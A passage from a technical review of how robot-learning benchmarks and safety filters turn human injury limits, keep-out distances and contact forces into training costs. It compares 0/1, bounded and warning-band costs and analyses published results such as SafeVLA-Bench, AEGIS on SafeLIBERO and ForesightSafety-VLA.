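| Speed limit | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

The hand can tolerate a faster robot than the chest can, even though the hand is stiffer, because it is light and moves out of the way. If the robot's mass increases from 10 to 100 kilograms, the speed limit for the hand hardly changes, at 1.32 metres per second, while the limit for the chest falls to 0.33.

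These figures assume that the body part can recoil. If the hand lies on a worktop and the robot comes down on it, the hand absorbs all the robot's energy, and the limit is 140 newtons. The same calculation then gives a speed limit of 0.16 metres per second, even without counting the push of the motors. A speed cost for hands could be wrong by a factor of eight if it does not account for what is behind them.

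Any error in the force limit carries over to the speed limit. With the 110 newtons that Behrens and colleagues measured for the breastbone, the speed limit for the chest drops from 0.63 to 0.25 metres per second. An earlier version of ISO 10218 included 0.25 metres per second as one of its conditions for sharing a workspace. Haddadin and colleagues called those conditions too strict by more than a factor of ten, but they were judging them by the risk of broken bones. Judged by pain in the chest, the old speed limit looks about right for a 10-kilogram robot.

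### From the limit to a cost

A designer has three main ways to turn such limits into a cost signal.

- **Predicted energy.** At each control step, the program works out ½μv² for every robot link that is heading towards a nearby body part. The step costs 1 if the result exceeds F²/(2k) for that part. The cost appears before contact, and it doesn't depend on how soft the simulator makes the collision.
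- **Speed near a person.** The program compares the speed of the arm with a fixed ceiling whenever someone is within reach. This needs the least information, but the ceiling has to suit the heaviest load and the most sensitive body part, so the robot will often be slower than necessary.
- **Force above a regional limit.** The simulator reports the force on each part of a simulated person, and the program looks up the limit for that part. Steady pressing suits this method best, because simulated forces are more reliable there.

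Simulator contact settings can badly distort the third kind of cost for impacts. When the 10-kilogram robot hits a free hand at 1.36 metres per second, the body model gives a force of 280 newtons. With MuJoCo's default contact softness, the formula for the mug on the shelf gives a peak of only about 77 newtons. A policy trained with that lower force could move more than three times as fast before the cost registered a violation. Matching the simulated contact stiffness to that of the body part would reduce the error.

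The pressure limits are even harder to use, because a rigid-body simulator reports contact points but not the area over which the force spreads. A cost based on force alone would give the same score to the flat of a hand and the corner of a metal bracket if they pressed with the same force.

None of the training methods described so far uses a cost of this kind. Fan and colleagues come closest, since their safety labels include the 200-newton ceiling and they trained a policy on those labels. But the unsafe successes in that trial almost always involved a bystander object that had moved more than 5 millimetres, so the training hardly tested the force limit. Cui and colleagues simulate human hands, but their policies imitated collision-free demonstrations, so training never used the force on a hand as a cost.

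Other work that simulates people records too little to apply these limits. TouchSafeBench, the benchmark in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026), places a mobile robot and a walking or working person in the same rooms for 2,940 episodes. At each step the simulator records whether the robot touches the person, but not the force or energy, so a brush against a sleeve counts the same as a blow. Close passes without contact count as safe however fast the robot is moving. These labels suit the benchmark's purpose of testing whether vision-language models recognise collisions, but as a training cost they would teach a robot to avoid touching people without teaching it to slow down near them.

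### Judging furniture by a limit for people

SafeVLA-Bench applies a 200-newton force ceiling to a scene with no people in it, though Fan and colleagues took the figure from the ISO/TS 15066 limits for regions of the human body. Those limits range from 65 newtons for a clamped face to 220 for a clamped thigh, and no region has a limit of 200.

A measured force can be compared directly with an injury limit when the robot presses steadily. If a robot arm presses on a cabinet with 200 newtons and someone's hand is in between, the hand receives 200 newtons, well above its clamping limit of 140 newtons.

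For impacts the connection is much weaker, because the force depends on what the robot hits. Suppose a cabinet deflects by 1 millimetre for every 1,000 newtons. By the same spring model, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms would hit it with 200 newtons at only 6 centimetres per second. The same movement would push on a person's chest with about 28 newtons, a fifth of the clamping limit. Most of the recorded violations seem to be brief impacts like this. In the episodes with a violation, the median longest stretch above the ceiling was one control step (50 milliseconds) in LIBERO and four (200 milliseconds) in RoboCasa-365.

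The figure is far too high to serve as a damage limit for fragile objects. Fan and colleagues also define a stricter limit of 50 newtons for pressing fragile held objects against furniture, but they don't use it in the main results. Even that limit is about ten times the force at which the finite-element calculation predicts an egg will first crack.

They also count a contact of 400 newtons as a severe violation because ISO/TS 15066 allows twice the force in transient contact, and they describe this as a heuristic. In the specification, however, the limit doubles because people tolerate more force when the contact is brief and they can recoil. The factor doesn't measure how much worse the harm becomes as force increases. The reason for it also doesn't fully apply to a cabinet fixed to the wall, which can't recoil.

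A benchmark could estimate the danger to people more directly, even in scenes without people. If it recorded the arm's speed and effective mass at each moment, the spring model could give the force on a hand or chest in the arm's path. Fan and colleagues compute the speed of the robot's hand and check it against 1 metre per second, but they leave the result out of the safety score because their recordings lack the distance to people, the load and the stopping distance. At that speed, a 10-kilogram robot would hit a chest with about 450 newtons, well over the transient limit of 280 newtons, even if it never touched any furniture.

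## How are keep-out zones and distances turned into costs?

A cost based on distance can rise before the robot hits anything, whereas a force limit responds only after contact. The program computes this cost from the gap between the robot and the protected region, called a keep-out zone. The cost barely depends on the simulator's contact settings, but it needs accurate shapes and positions.

### Measuring the gap

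Real surfaces are too irregular for fast distance calculations, so designers enclose each robot link and obstacle in a simple shape. Spheres need the least computation, because the gap between two of them is the distance between their centres minus both radii. Capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, suit forearms. Boxes suit shelves, and ellipsoids suit grippers and bottles. As in the simulator's contact list, the result is a signed distance, which is negative when the shapes overlap.

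A loosely fitting shape rules out movements that would be safe. If the cereal box measures 30 by 20 by 6 centimetres, the smallest sphere around it is 37 centimetres across, and using that sphere would rule out most gaps on the shelf. The smallest ellipsoid is 10 centimetres thick but 52 centimetres tall. A box, or several small spheres, fits much better.

A signed distance field gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest obstacle surface, with negative values inside obstacles, so the surroundings don't have to be represented by simple shapes. The program looks up the field's value at many points on the robot's surface and keeps the smallest. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) uses such a field to choose between planned movements.

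Geometric approximations can also overstate the gap. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) treats the gripper as an ellipsoid and the obstacle as a sphere. To save time, it measures from a point on the gripper's surface that is only roughly the closest to the obstacle. The formula can therefore overstate the gap but never understate it while the obstacle's centre is outside the ellipsoid. For a gripper with half-widths of 6 and 12 centimetres and a 3-centimetre-radius sphere centred 12 centimetres away along both axes, it gives 6.4 centimetres instead of 5.5, and the safety margin has to cover the difference.

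The robot's shape also changes when it picks something up. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that corrects a VLA's commands on SafeLIBERO, a set of LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. The robot avoided collisions in 76.7 per cent of episodes when the filter protected only the robot's body, and in 91.2 per cent when it also protected the held object.

Including the held object makes the gap zero at the moment of grasping, because the object is still resting on the table. A cost would therefore start at once unless the designer exempts the object's starting surface and destination, as Huang and colleagues' contact list does. Wilkinson and colleagues removed the pick-up and placement targets from their physical robot's obstacle map.

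### Three ways to charge for closeness

Let d be the signed distance to a protected object and v the speed at which the robot is approaching it. Three common forms of cost are

$$c_{\text{entry}}=\begin{cases}1 & d<0\\0 & d\ge 0\end{cases}\qquad c_{\text{linear}}=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\Big(1-\frac{d}{m}\Big)\qquad c_{\text{speed}}=\begin{cases}1 & d<v\,t_r+\dfrac{v^2}{2a}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

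The entry cost applies only inside the zone. The linear cost grows from 0 at the edge of a margin m to 1 at the surface, and some benchmark scores use the same shape as a warning band. The speed-dependent cost uses the stopping distance as its margin, which is the distance covered during the reaction delay t_r plus the braking distance at a deceleration a.

Suppose a gripper approaches the wineglass at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It covers 5 centimetres before braking and 5 while braking, so the margin is 10 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, the margin would be 30 centimetres. The table compares the three costs, using a fixed margin of 5 centimetres for the linear one.

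| Situation | Entry | Linear | Speed-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm away, approaching at 0.05 m/s | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 cm away, approaching at 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 cm away, moving away | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Overlapping the glass | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the collision is already unavoidable. Only 3 centimetres remain for braking after the delay, so the gripper hits the glass at 0.32 metres per second. The other two costs are still zero at that point. The speed-dependent cost also does not penalize the slow approach, which is how a careful person would reach past a glass.

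If the protected person or object can move, the margin must also include the distance it could travel while the robot stops. The arm in the example takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 48 centimetres.

The main advantage of measuring distance rather than contact is the early signal. Haddadin and colleagues found in their crash tests that a robot that reacts only to contact is too late to soften a blow.

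### What distance gets wrong

Passing close to objects is often harmless, and an arm putting a cereal box on a crowded shelf has to come within centimetres of them. A linear cost penalises every step the arm spends that close. When O'Mahoney and colleagues ranked planned movements by clearance, the robot tended to take very roundabout paths and often failed the task. They therefore penalised only overlap, and still got early warning of collisions by checking each plan before the robot carried it out. An overlap cost calculated from movements that have already happened can't provide this warning.

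Keep-out zones can also prevent a robot from reaching into clutter. In *IMPACT*, Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025) built 20 simulated tabletop scenes in which the robot had to reach a target among other objects. Planners that forbade all contact succeeded in 15 to 29 per cent of attempts. A planner that could push sturdy objects aside succeeded in 74 per cent, even though success also required limited contact time and little displacement of fragile objects. Similarly, O'Mahoney and colleagues left out about a fifth of SafeLIBERO because every grasp or placement in their training data would have collided with an obstacle there.

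The object the robot is meant to grasp can't have a keep-out zone, so the program must know which object that is. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies it from the VLA's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its actions. If no object stands out, the paper's filter treats everything as an obstacle, which is cautious but may block the grasp.

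These costs depend on object positions, which a simulator supplies exactly but a physical robot has to estimate. If an estimate is wrong or out of date, the keep-out zone will be in the wrong place.

### Limiting how fast the gap may shrink

A control barrier function is a measure of safety, here the gap h beyond a chosen margin, combined with a rule about how fast it may shrink. English and colleagues use the version for separate time steps:

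$$h_{t+1}\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h_t,\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

With γ at 0.2, a gap of 10 centimetres may shrink to no less than 8 in one step, then 6.4, then 5.1. The robot can keep approaching but never crosses the boundary, provided that it starts on the safe side and can always obey the rule. A filter enforces the rule by making the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies it. The rule could also define a cost that penalizes any shortfall below the permitted gap.

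The braking assumption also matters for AEGIS, the filter presented in *VLSA*. AEGIS limits the approach speed to ten times the gap per second, so a gripper 5 centimetres away may approach at 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, it must brake at 5 metres per second squared to stay within the limit, twice what the arm in the example can manage. The filter would not intervene in the second row of the table, even though the collision is already unavoidable. Wilkinson and colleagues state that the guarantee carries over to the real arm only if the arm follows the commanded speeds closely enough.

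According to English and colleagues, filters that check only the next action also intervene late, with large corrections, and can leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle. Their alternative applies the rule to all ten planned actions while the VLA is still generating them, so the rest of the plan can adapt.

### AEGIS on SafeLIBERO

AEGIS works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
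2. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth data from two cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of 3D points.
3. The program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper.
4. Twenty times a second, a solver applies the barrier rule to the VLA's command.

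SafeLIBERO, built to test this, adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or in the robot's path. It has 50 episodes for each of 32 scenarios, or 1,600 in total. The original test counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 millimetre, so nudging a carton counts the same as toppling it.

*VLSA* compares two unfiltered VLAs, π0.5 (from Physical Intelligence) and OpenVLA-OFT, with π0.5 plus AEGIS. The table also includes two later re-tests. In every row with π0.5 or OpenVLA-OFT, the robot can control both the position and orientation of its gripper.

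| Tested by | Policy | No collision | Success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | OpenVLA-OFT | 11.3% | 26.2% | Not reported |
| *VLSA* | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% | Not reported |
| *VLSA* | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% | Not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | π0.5 | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | π0.5 with AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | π0.5 with their own filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
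| O'Mahoney and colleagues | Small policy with AEGIS | 64.2% | 35.9% | 26.6% |

The 11.3 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT is the average of its results on the four groups of tasks. *VLSA* reports an average of 5.7 per cent, which doesn't match those results. When the robot controlled only the gripper's position, AEGIS did better still, avoiding collisions in 77.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 18.7 per cent for π0.5 alone.

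AEGIS raised the success rate because collisions often ruin the task, for example when a toppled obstacle hides the target. But on the longest tasks the rate fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. *VLSA* notes that avoiding an obstacle can take the robot to positions that were rare in the VLA's training, where it may behave erratically. The small policy in the last row had the same difficulty, and many of its attempts timed out.

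AEGIS provably prevents the gripper from hitting the obstacle, assuming the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. Step 3 can break that assumption, since the farthest points of a tall bottle may be its neck. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions to this kind of error, to picking or locating the wrong object, and to the rest of the arm, which the filter doesn't protect.

Wilkinson and colleagues' filter covers the whole arm and the held object. With it, the robot had about a third as many collisions as with AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, so the two methods had similar rates of success without collision. The VLA sometimes tried to grasp an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch.

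English and colleagues report 82.8 per cent collision avoidance and 81.6 per cent success, compared with 77.9 and 68.1 per cent for AEGIS. The comparison probably favours their method, because they took obstacle positions directly from the simulator. The AEGIS figures are identical to those in *VLSA*, where the system had to find the obstacle with cameras.

### Weighting zones by what they protect

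A plain distance cost is the same for a cushion and a wineglass at the same distance. Multiplying each object's cost by a weight can fix this, and vision-language models can suggest the weights, so nobody has to list every object by hand. Ling and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how badly each object tolerates contact, from 0 to 10. In one scene, it rated a wineglass 8 and a toy bear 3.

Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour tested how consistently vision-language models rate damage risk in *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*. They generated 100 photorealistic images of objects about to hit a robot and asked four models to rate the risk of damage to the robot and to the object on a scale from 0 to 10.

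| Category | Risk to the robot | Risk to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Soft objects | Among the lowest | Lowest, but varied within the category |
| Mushrooms, plants | Among the lowest | High |
| Animals | Medium | High |
| Water, dust | Medium, with large differences between models | Not rated |
| Bulky and sharp objects | Highest | Models disagreed |

The disagreements are understandable. The images don't show whether the robot is waterproof, and soft objects included both plush toys and balloons, which aren't equally fragile. Only GLM-4.6V gave bulky objects a low risk of being damaged, which is reasonable for stones and wrenches. Separating risk to the robot from risk to the object is also useful, because a single weight would either overstate the danger a mushroom poses to the robot or understate how easily the mushroom is damaged.

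These ratings are plausible, but Kiemel and colleagues didn't compare them with measured damage, so agreement between models isn't evidence of accuracy. The images also don't show speed, so they suggest scaling the ratings by relative speed where it is known. A weighted sum treats touching the glass, rated 8, as 2.7 times as bad as touching the bear, rated 3, but the ratings don't establish that ratio. Weights of this kind seem good enough for choosing which object to push, but too crude for setting a cost limit.

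The right weight also depends on the surroundings. In USC Viterbi's *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe* (2026), Karan Owalekar, a developer of IMPACT, points out that a plastic bottle next to a glass one is just as risky, because it will knock into the glass. IMPACT therefore simulates small variations of each push and lowers the push's safety score if the object would hit something else. Suppose the plastic bottle has a cost of 3 and pushing it towards the glass has a safety score of 0.2 out of 1. With equal weighting, that push has a cost of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 5.5, while a push in a safe direction has a much lower cost. Accounting for direction raised the planner's success rate from 57.5 to 73.75 per cent.

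Keep-out zones can also depend on what the robot is holding. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a robot holding a cup of water must not pass above a laptop, and one holding a candle must not pass below a balloon. Such a zone can cover empty space that becomes harmless to enter once the robot puts the cup down.

Some spatial limits don't protect any particular object. For example, engineers often confine a gripper to a fixed box of space. Leaving the box is easy to detect, but Fan and colleagues exclude these workspace bounds from the SafeVLA-Bench score because they are specific to a robot and its controller and don't carry over to other benchmarks. A robot with a longer arm would need a different box in the same kitchen, even if the glasses were in the same places.

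## Should a harder violation cost more?

After setting a threshold, such as a maximum force or the edge of a keep-out zone, a designer must decide how much cost to assign to violations. Many cost functions assign 1 to any violation. Others increase with severity, meaning how far the violation goes past the threshold. The choice matters because different rules can rank the same two episodes in opposite order.

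### Four forms and one example

Let F be the contact force at a control step and L the ceiling, here 200 newtons. Four common forms are

$$c_{\text{0/1}}=\begin{cases}1 & F\ge L\\0 & F<L\end{cases}\qquad c_{\text{excess}}=\max(0,\,F-L)$$

$$c_{\text{bounded}}=\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,F-L)}{S-L}\Big)\qquad c_{\text{band}}=\max\big(0,\ F-(L-b)\big)$$

The excess cost rises by 1 for every newton above the ceiling, with no upper limit. The bounded cost also rises, but stops at 1 when the force reaches a "severe" threshold S, here 400 newtons. The warning-band cost starts b newtons below the ceiling, here at 150 newtons.

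Suppose the robot presses on a cabinet in three episodes. The bounded cost counts only the worst step, while the other three costs add up all the steps.

| Cost | A: three steps at 210 N | B: one step at 500 N | C: ten steps at 190 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Excess | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| Bounded, worst step | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Warning band | 180 | 350 | 400 |

A is three times as bad as B under the 0/1 cost. B is ten times as bad as A under the excess cost and twenty times as bad under the bounded cost. The 0/1 order is hard to justify for a cabinet, because a panel that withstands 210 newtons once will probably withstand it for 150 milliseconds, while 500 newtons may dent it. The warning band ranks B worse than A, as it should, but it also ranks C worst, although C never reaches the ceiling.

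A harder blow does not always do more harm, though. A wineglass that breaks at 50 newtons is just as broken at 500, so a bounded cost suits it, provided the threshold was set for the wineglass rather than for furniture.

### What each form does to learning

A limit on a 0/1 cost can be stated as a rate, such as one unsafe step in forty, which a person can judge without knowing anything about the simulator. A limit on summed excess force has a physical unit once each value is multiplied by the length of the step. Episode B then has 15 newton-seconds and episode A has 1.5, but few people could say how much is acceptable in a kitchen. A bounded cost has no unit, and an average of 0.05 could mean that every episode is slightly over the ceiling or that one in twenty is severe. A limit on a cost with a warning band is the hardest to interpret because the total combines near misses and violations.

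Suppose a policy usually hits the cabinet at 500 newtons and, by chance, tries a 300-newton hit. The 0/1 cost is 1 both times, so it doesn't steer training toward the gentler hit. The excess falls from 300 to 100, and the bounded cost falls from 1 to 0.5. Only the warning band distinguishes between forces below the 200-newton limit. The other costs still give some early signal during training, because the policy varies its actions at random and one that averages 190 newtons will sometimes exceed 200, but that signal fades as the variation shrinks.

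**Rare large values.** Training estimates the average cost from a batch of attempts. Suppose a batch contains 100 attempts, one attempt in five has a single step at 210 newtons, and one in a hundred has a single blow of 2,200 newtons.

| Cost | True average per attempt | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0.21 | 19% |
| Bounded | 0.02 | 50% |
| Warning band | 32.5 | 63% |
| Excess | 22 | 90% |

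More than a third of the batches would contain no heavy blow, and their average excess would be about 2. With a limit of 10, a Lagrange multiplier would fall after each of those batches, even though the policy's true average is twice the limit. The 0/1 estimate is steadier partly because the heavy blow hardly affects it. Removing that blow would lower the average only from 0.21 to 0.20.

Any error in the simulated force also becomes an error in the excess cost, and the simulated force of an impact can change tenfold with the contact settings. A bounded cost limits this error because 450 and 4,500 newtons both give a cost of 1.

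Under the first three forms, a force of 199 newtons has zero cost, so if pressing harder saves time, training favors forces close to the ceiling. A warning band lowers the zero-cost limit to 150 newtons and raises the cost gradually from there to the ceiling.

A CMDP allows several costs, so a designer could use two 0/1 costs, one with a ceiling of 200 newtons and a modest limit, the other with a ceiling of 400 newtons and a limit close to zero. Both limits would still be easy to interpret, and harder contacts would face the stricter one. The frequency of rare, hard contacts would remain difficult to estimate, but a limit on the 400-newton cost would at least keep the 210-newton contacts from hiding them.

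### Designs that mix the forms

*ALORE* (2026), which trains a walking robot with an arm to move large objects, uses the 0/1 form for unwanted contact, counting the parts of the robot's body and legs that carry more than a threshold force. The same reward uses a smooth step to penalise a gripper that is too close to the body. If the distance is in metres, the penalty is half its maximum at the threshold and about an eighth of its maximum one centimetre further out. A smooth step would also work for force.

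*Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (2020) reduces the reward linearly as the contact force moves away from the desired insertion force. If the force exceeds the maximum, the robot loses 50 points and the episode ends, while completing the task earns 100 to 200 points. The robot therefore gets feedback well before the force reaches the maximum, and the system needs no collision detector.

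Habitat 2.0, a simulator of furnished apartments, also combines a per-step penalty with a force limit that ends the episode. The published reward for picking up an object subtracts max(0.001 C, 1.0) at each step, where C is the collision force in newtons. The "max" is almost certainly a misprint for "min". Under the printed formula, a robot that touched nothing for 200 steps would lose 200 points, ten times the reward for success, and the force would make no difference until it passed 1,000 newtons.

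Later work supports this reading. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), which builds on Habitat 2.0, prints "max" for picking but "min" for placing and navigation in an otherwise identical expression. AI Habitat's documentation for the *RearrangePickRewardMeasurementConfig class* lists a penalty per newton and a separate "max_force_pen", whose name implies a cap.

If the formula is read as "min", the penalty increases linearly with force, starting at zero force, until it reaches a cap. The cap matters a great deal, as episodes A and B show.

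| Version | Penalty per newton | Force at which the cap applies | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat 2.0 | 0.001 | 1,000 N | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation* | 0.001 | 200 N | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Current default settings | 0.0001 | 100 N | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All three versions rank A as worse, as the 0/1 cost does. In the last two, both forces are above the cap, so the penalty depends only on the number of steps. A designer who wants severity to matter has to set the cap well above the forces the robot produces.

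The terminating limit adds a much larger penalty. In Habitat 2.0, a picking episode ends when the accumulated force passes 5,000 newtons, and the robot loses 10 points, half the reward for success. It also loses any reward it could still have earned, so the same blow loses it more reward early in an episode than near the end. Neither A nor B comes close to this limit. The documentation also describes a setting that limits instantaneous force (AI Habitat's *habitat.config.default structured configs.ForceTerminateMeasurementConfig*). B would trigger a limit of 400 newtons, but A would not.

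Such penalties can make long tasks harder to learn. When *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation* trained a single policy for a whole household task, it removed both the collision penalty and the terminating limit to ease training.

### A warning band in practice

The most developed warning-band cost belongs to *ForesightSafety-VLA*. For each kind of hazard k, the benchmark computes a margin q, such as the allowed force minus the measured force, or the clearance minus the smallest allowed gap. A negative margin is a violation. A margin between 0 and a soft threshold ε is a warning. The cost is

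$$c_k=g_k\big(\max(0,\ \varepsilon_k-q_k)\big),\qquad \mathrm{CC}=\sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_k\,c_k(s_t)$$

where g is any function that grows with its input, w is a weight for each hazard and CC is the cumulative cost. The hazards are force, heat, closeness to obstacles and edges, the distance between two arms, and the order of actions. The last fits this scheme badly, since a robot either opened the door before inserting the dish or it didn't.

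*ForesightSafety-VLA* built its benchmark of 66 scenarios by adding hazards, tight clearances and required sequences of actions to existing simulated tasks. It reports full results for four policies, with normalised costs. The violation column below adds unsafe successes and unsafe failures.

| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Cumulative cost | Safe successes | Safe successes, discounted for cost |
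|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 21% | 0.18 | 42% | 35% |
| RDT | 36% | 0.29 | 30% | 22% |
| DP | 42% | 0.34 | 24% | 16% |
| ACT | 49% | 0.39 | 20% | 12% |

The cumulative cost is close to 0.8 times the violation rate in every row, so at this level the graded cost adds almost nothing to a simple count of unsafe episodes. The graded cost is more informative about single episodes. In one, a robot lifted a pot successfully but briefly crossed a spatial boundary and spent about 40 per cent of the episode in the warning band for heat. A count of violations would record only the crossing.

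The last column multiplies each safe success by exp(−CC/T), where T is the length of the episode. This lowers ACT's score by 40 per cent, although its safe successes contain no violations. Even allowing for rounding, that discount implies an average cost of at least 0.44 in those episodes, more than ACT's average of 0.39 over all episodes. If both figures use the same normalisation, time in the warning band can outweigh violations, as it did in episode C. How often this happens depends on the weights and the widths of the bands, and Fan and colleagues list the benchmark's thresholds as unspecified.

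The costs also depend strongly on the kind of hazard. Heat had the highest costs, 0.26 for the best policy and 0.54 for the worst, and the order of actions had the lowest, 0.14 and 0.29. Changing the scene layout or degrading the camera image raised the cost much more than rephrasing the instruction, unless the new instruction was ambiguous or malicious.

### The Violation Severity Index

Fan and colleagues use a bounded cost to score severity in SafeVLA-Bench. For each constraint φ that applies to episode e, they compute a depth

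$$d_{e,\phi}=\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,-\rho_{e,\phi})}{|s_\phi-\tau_\phi|}\Big),\qquad v_e=\max_\phi d_{e,\phi},\qquad \mathrm{VSI}=\text{mean of } v_e$$

Here ρ is the smallest margin during the episode, τ is the threshold and s is the severe mark. The severe mark is twice the threshold for force, tilt, displacement and torque, and any contact of the arm with itself scores 1. With a force threshold of 200 newtons, a peak of 210 newtons gives ρ = −10 and a depth of 10/200 = 0.05. Safe episodes score 0, so the index equals the share of unsafe episodes times their average depth.

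Dividing by the distance to the severe mark puts newtons, degrees and millimetres on one scale, but it doesn't make equal scores equally harmful. A bowl that moves 10 millimetres and a contact of 400 newtons both score 1. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and say the index measures neither real-world risk nor cumulative harm.

Policies rank differently by severity than by frequency. In RoboCasa-365, the policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, 12.3 per cent of episodes, but the worst severity index, 0.318. Its successor, π0.5, had the best index, 0.195, but 19.8 per cent unsafe successes. This is partly because π0 often failed, and the index includes failures.

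Another part may be an error in the published scores. When Fan and colleagues relaxed the tilt limit from 20 to 30 degrees, a further 2.9 per cent of the RoboCasa-365 episodes counted as safe. Those episodes must have contained a tilt of more than 20 degrees and no other violation, so each had a depth of at least a third under the default limit of 15. Relaxing the limit to 30 degrees should therefore lower the index by at least 0.009, but it fell by only 0.001. Tilts seem to add almost nothing to the published index, which would favour π0.5, since it broke the tilt limit in 19.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 8.0 per cent for π0.

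### How far the verdict depends on the line

A graded cost still needs a threshold, and designers set it at very different levels. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), which trains a robot hand from a video of a person, flags a trial as unsafe if the force on the arm, or on a part of the hand below the table top, exceeds 20 newtons at any moment. The ceiling in SafeVLA-Bench is ten times as high.

Fan and colleagues rescored their recordings under other force ceilings. They also varied the other limits and recomputed the severity index. The agreement columns give the rank correlation between the resulting order of the policies and the default order.

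| Threshold changed | Safe episodes, LIBERO | Severity, LIBERO | Severity, RoboCasa-365 | Agreement, ranked by safe episodes | Agreement, ranked by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (200 N, 5 mm, 15°) | 78.1% | 0.139 | 0.251 | – | – |
| Force 100 N | 60.9% | 0.270 | 0.541 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Force 500 N | 87.0% | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Displacement 10 mm | 80.3% | 0.116 | 0.249 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
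| Displacement 50 mm | 84.5% | 0.083 | 0.245 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| All relaxed | 94.9% | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The severity index depends on the force ceiling even more than the share of safe episodes does. In RoboCasa-365, halving the ceiling multiplied the share of unsafe episodes by 1.4 and the index by 2.2. A severity of 0.25 therefore means little unless the force ceiling is reported with it.

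Changing the force ceiling reorders the policies less under the severity index than under the yes-or-no verdict. This makes sense because raising the ceiling slightly flips an episode at 210 newtons from unsafe to safe, but only lowers its severity from 0.05 to 0.

Fan and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.84 over their moderate changes, but nothing changed in 33 of the 90 comparisons, mostly because no robot came near the limit in question. Counting these as perfect agreement raises the average. In the other 57, average agreement was 0.75 and the top policy stayed first in 39. The index seems good enough to separate a careful policy from a rough one, but not to choose between two policies with similar scores.

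### Training with yes-or-no and graded signals

No study seems to have tested this directly by training the same robot policy in a CMDP once with a 0/1 cost and once with a graded cost. Zhang and colleagues trained with 0/1 costs, while Balaji and colleagues used a graded penalty, subtracting the health that objects lost. Their robots, tasks and algorithms differ too much for a comparison.

The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who fine-tuned one VLA, π0.5, in several ways on its own recorded attempts. They tested each version on the same 200 episodes of LIBERO's spatial tasks.

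| What the policy learned from | Signal | Safe episodes | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 85.0% | 0.107 |
| Random successes | None | 84.0% | 0.119 |
| Random safe successes | Yes or no | 86.0% | 0.113 |
| Safe successes with the widest margins | Graded | 86.5% | 0.091 |
| All attempts, labelled "good" or "bad" by a severity-based score | Graded, then yes or no | 84.0% | 0.151 |
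| Pairs of a safe and an unsafe success, average of three runs | Yes or no | 90.8% | 0.060 |

The third and fourth rows are the closest comparison because they differ only in how Fan and colleagues chose the safe examples. The graded choice produced one more safe episode in 200 and a lower severity. But each of these two rows comes from a single training run. The three runs behind the last row ranged from 88.5 to 94.5 per cent safe, so a difference of one episode is well within the variation between runs.

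The experiment's design explains much of the result in the fifth row, which makes it weaker evidence against graded signals than it appears. Each attempt's score was 1 for a safe success or 0 otherwise, minus its severity. Fan and colleagues labelled an attempt "good" if its score was at least the average of the eight attempts from the same start, so an unsafe attempt could count as good when the others were worse. Of the 1,600 attempts, 225 were failures or unsafe successes, but only 192 were labelled "bad", so the policy learned from at least 33 poor attempts as good ones.

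Training on pairs reduced the severity index by 44 per cent, although it did not use severity. This was mostly because violations became rarer, falling from 15.0 to 9.2 per cent of episodes. The average depth of the remaining violations fell only from about 0.71 to 0.65. That is roughly what to expect from a yes-or-no signal, which does not reward a policy for making its remaining violations milder.

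A fair test would train one policy under each form of cost and set every limit at the same fraction of the untrained policy's cost (Zhang and colleagues used 20 per cent). It would then compare the policies on a measure that none of the costs uses, such as the number of objects that break under a separate damage model, because each cost would otherwise favour the policy trained under it.

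## Over what period are costs counted?

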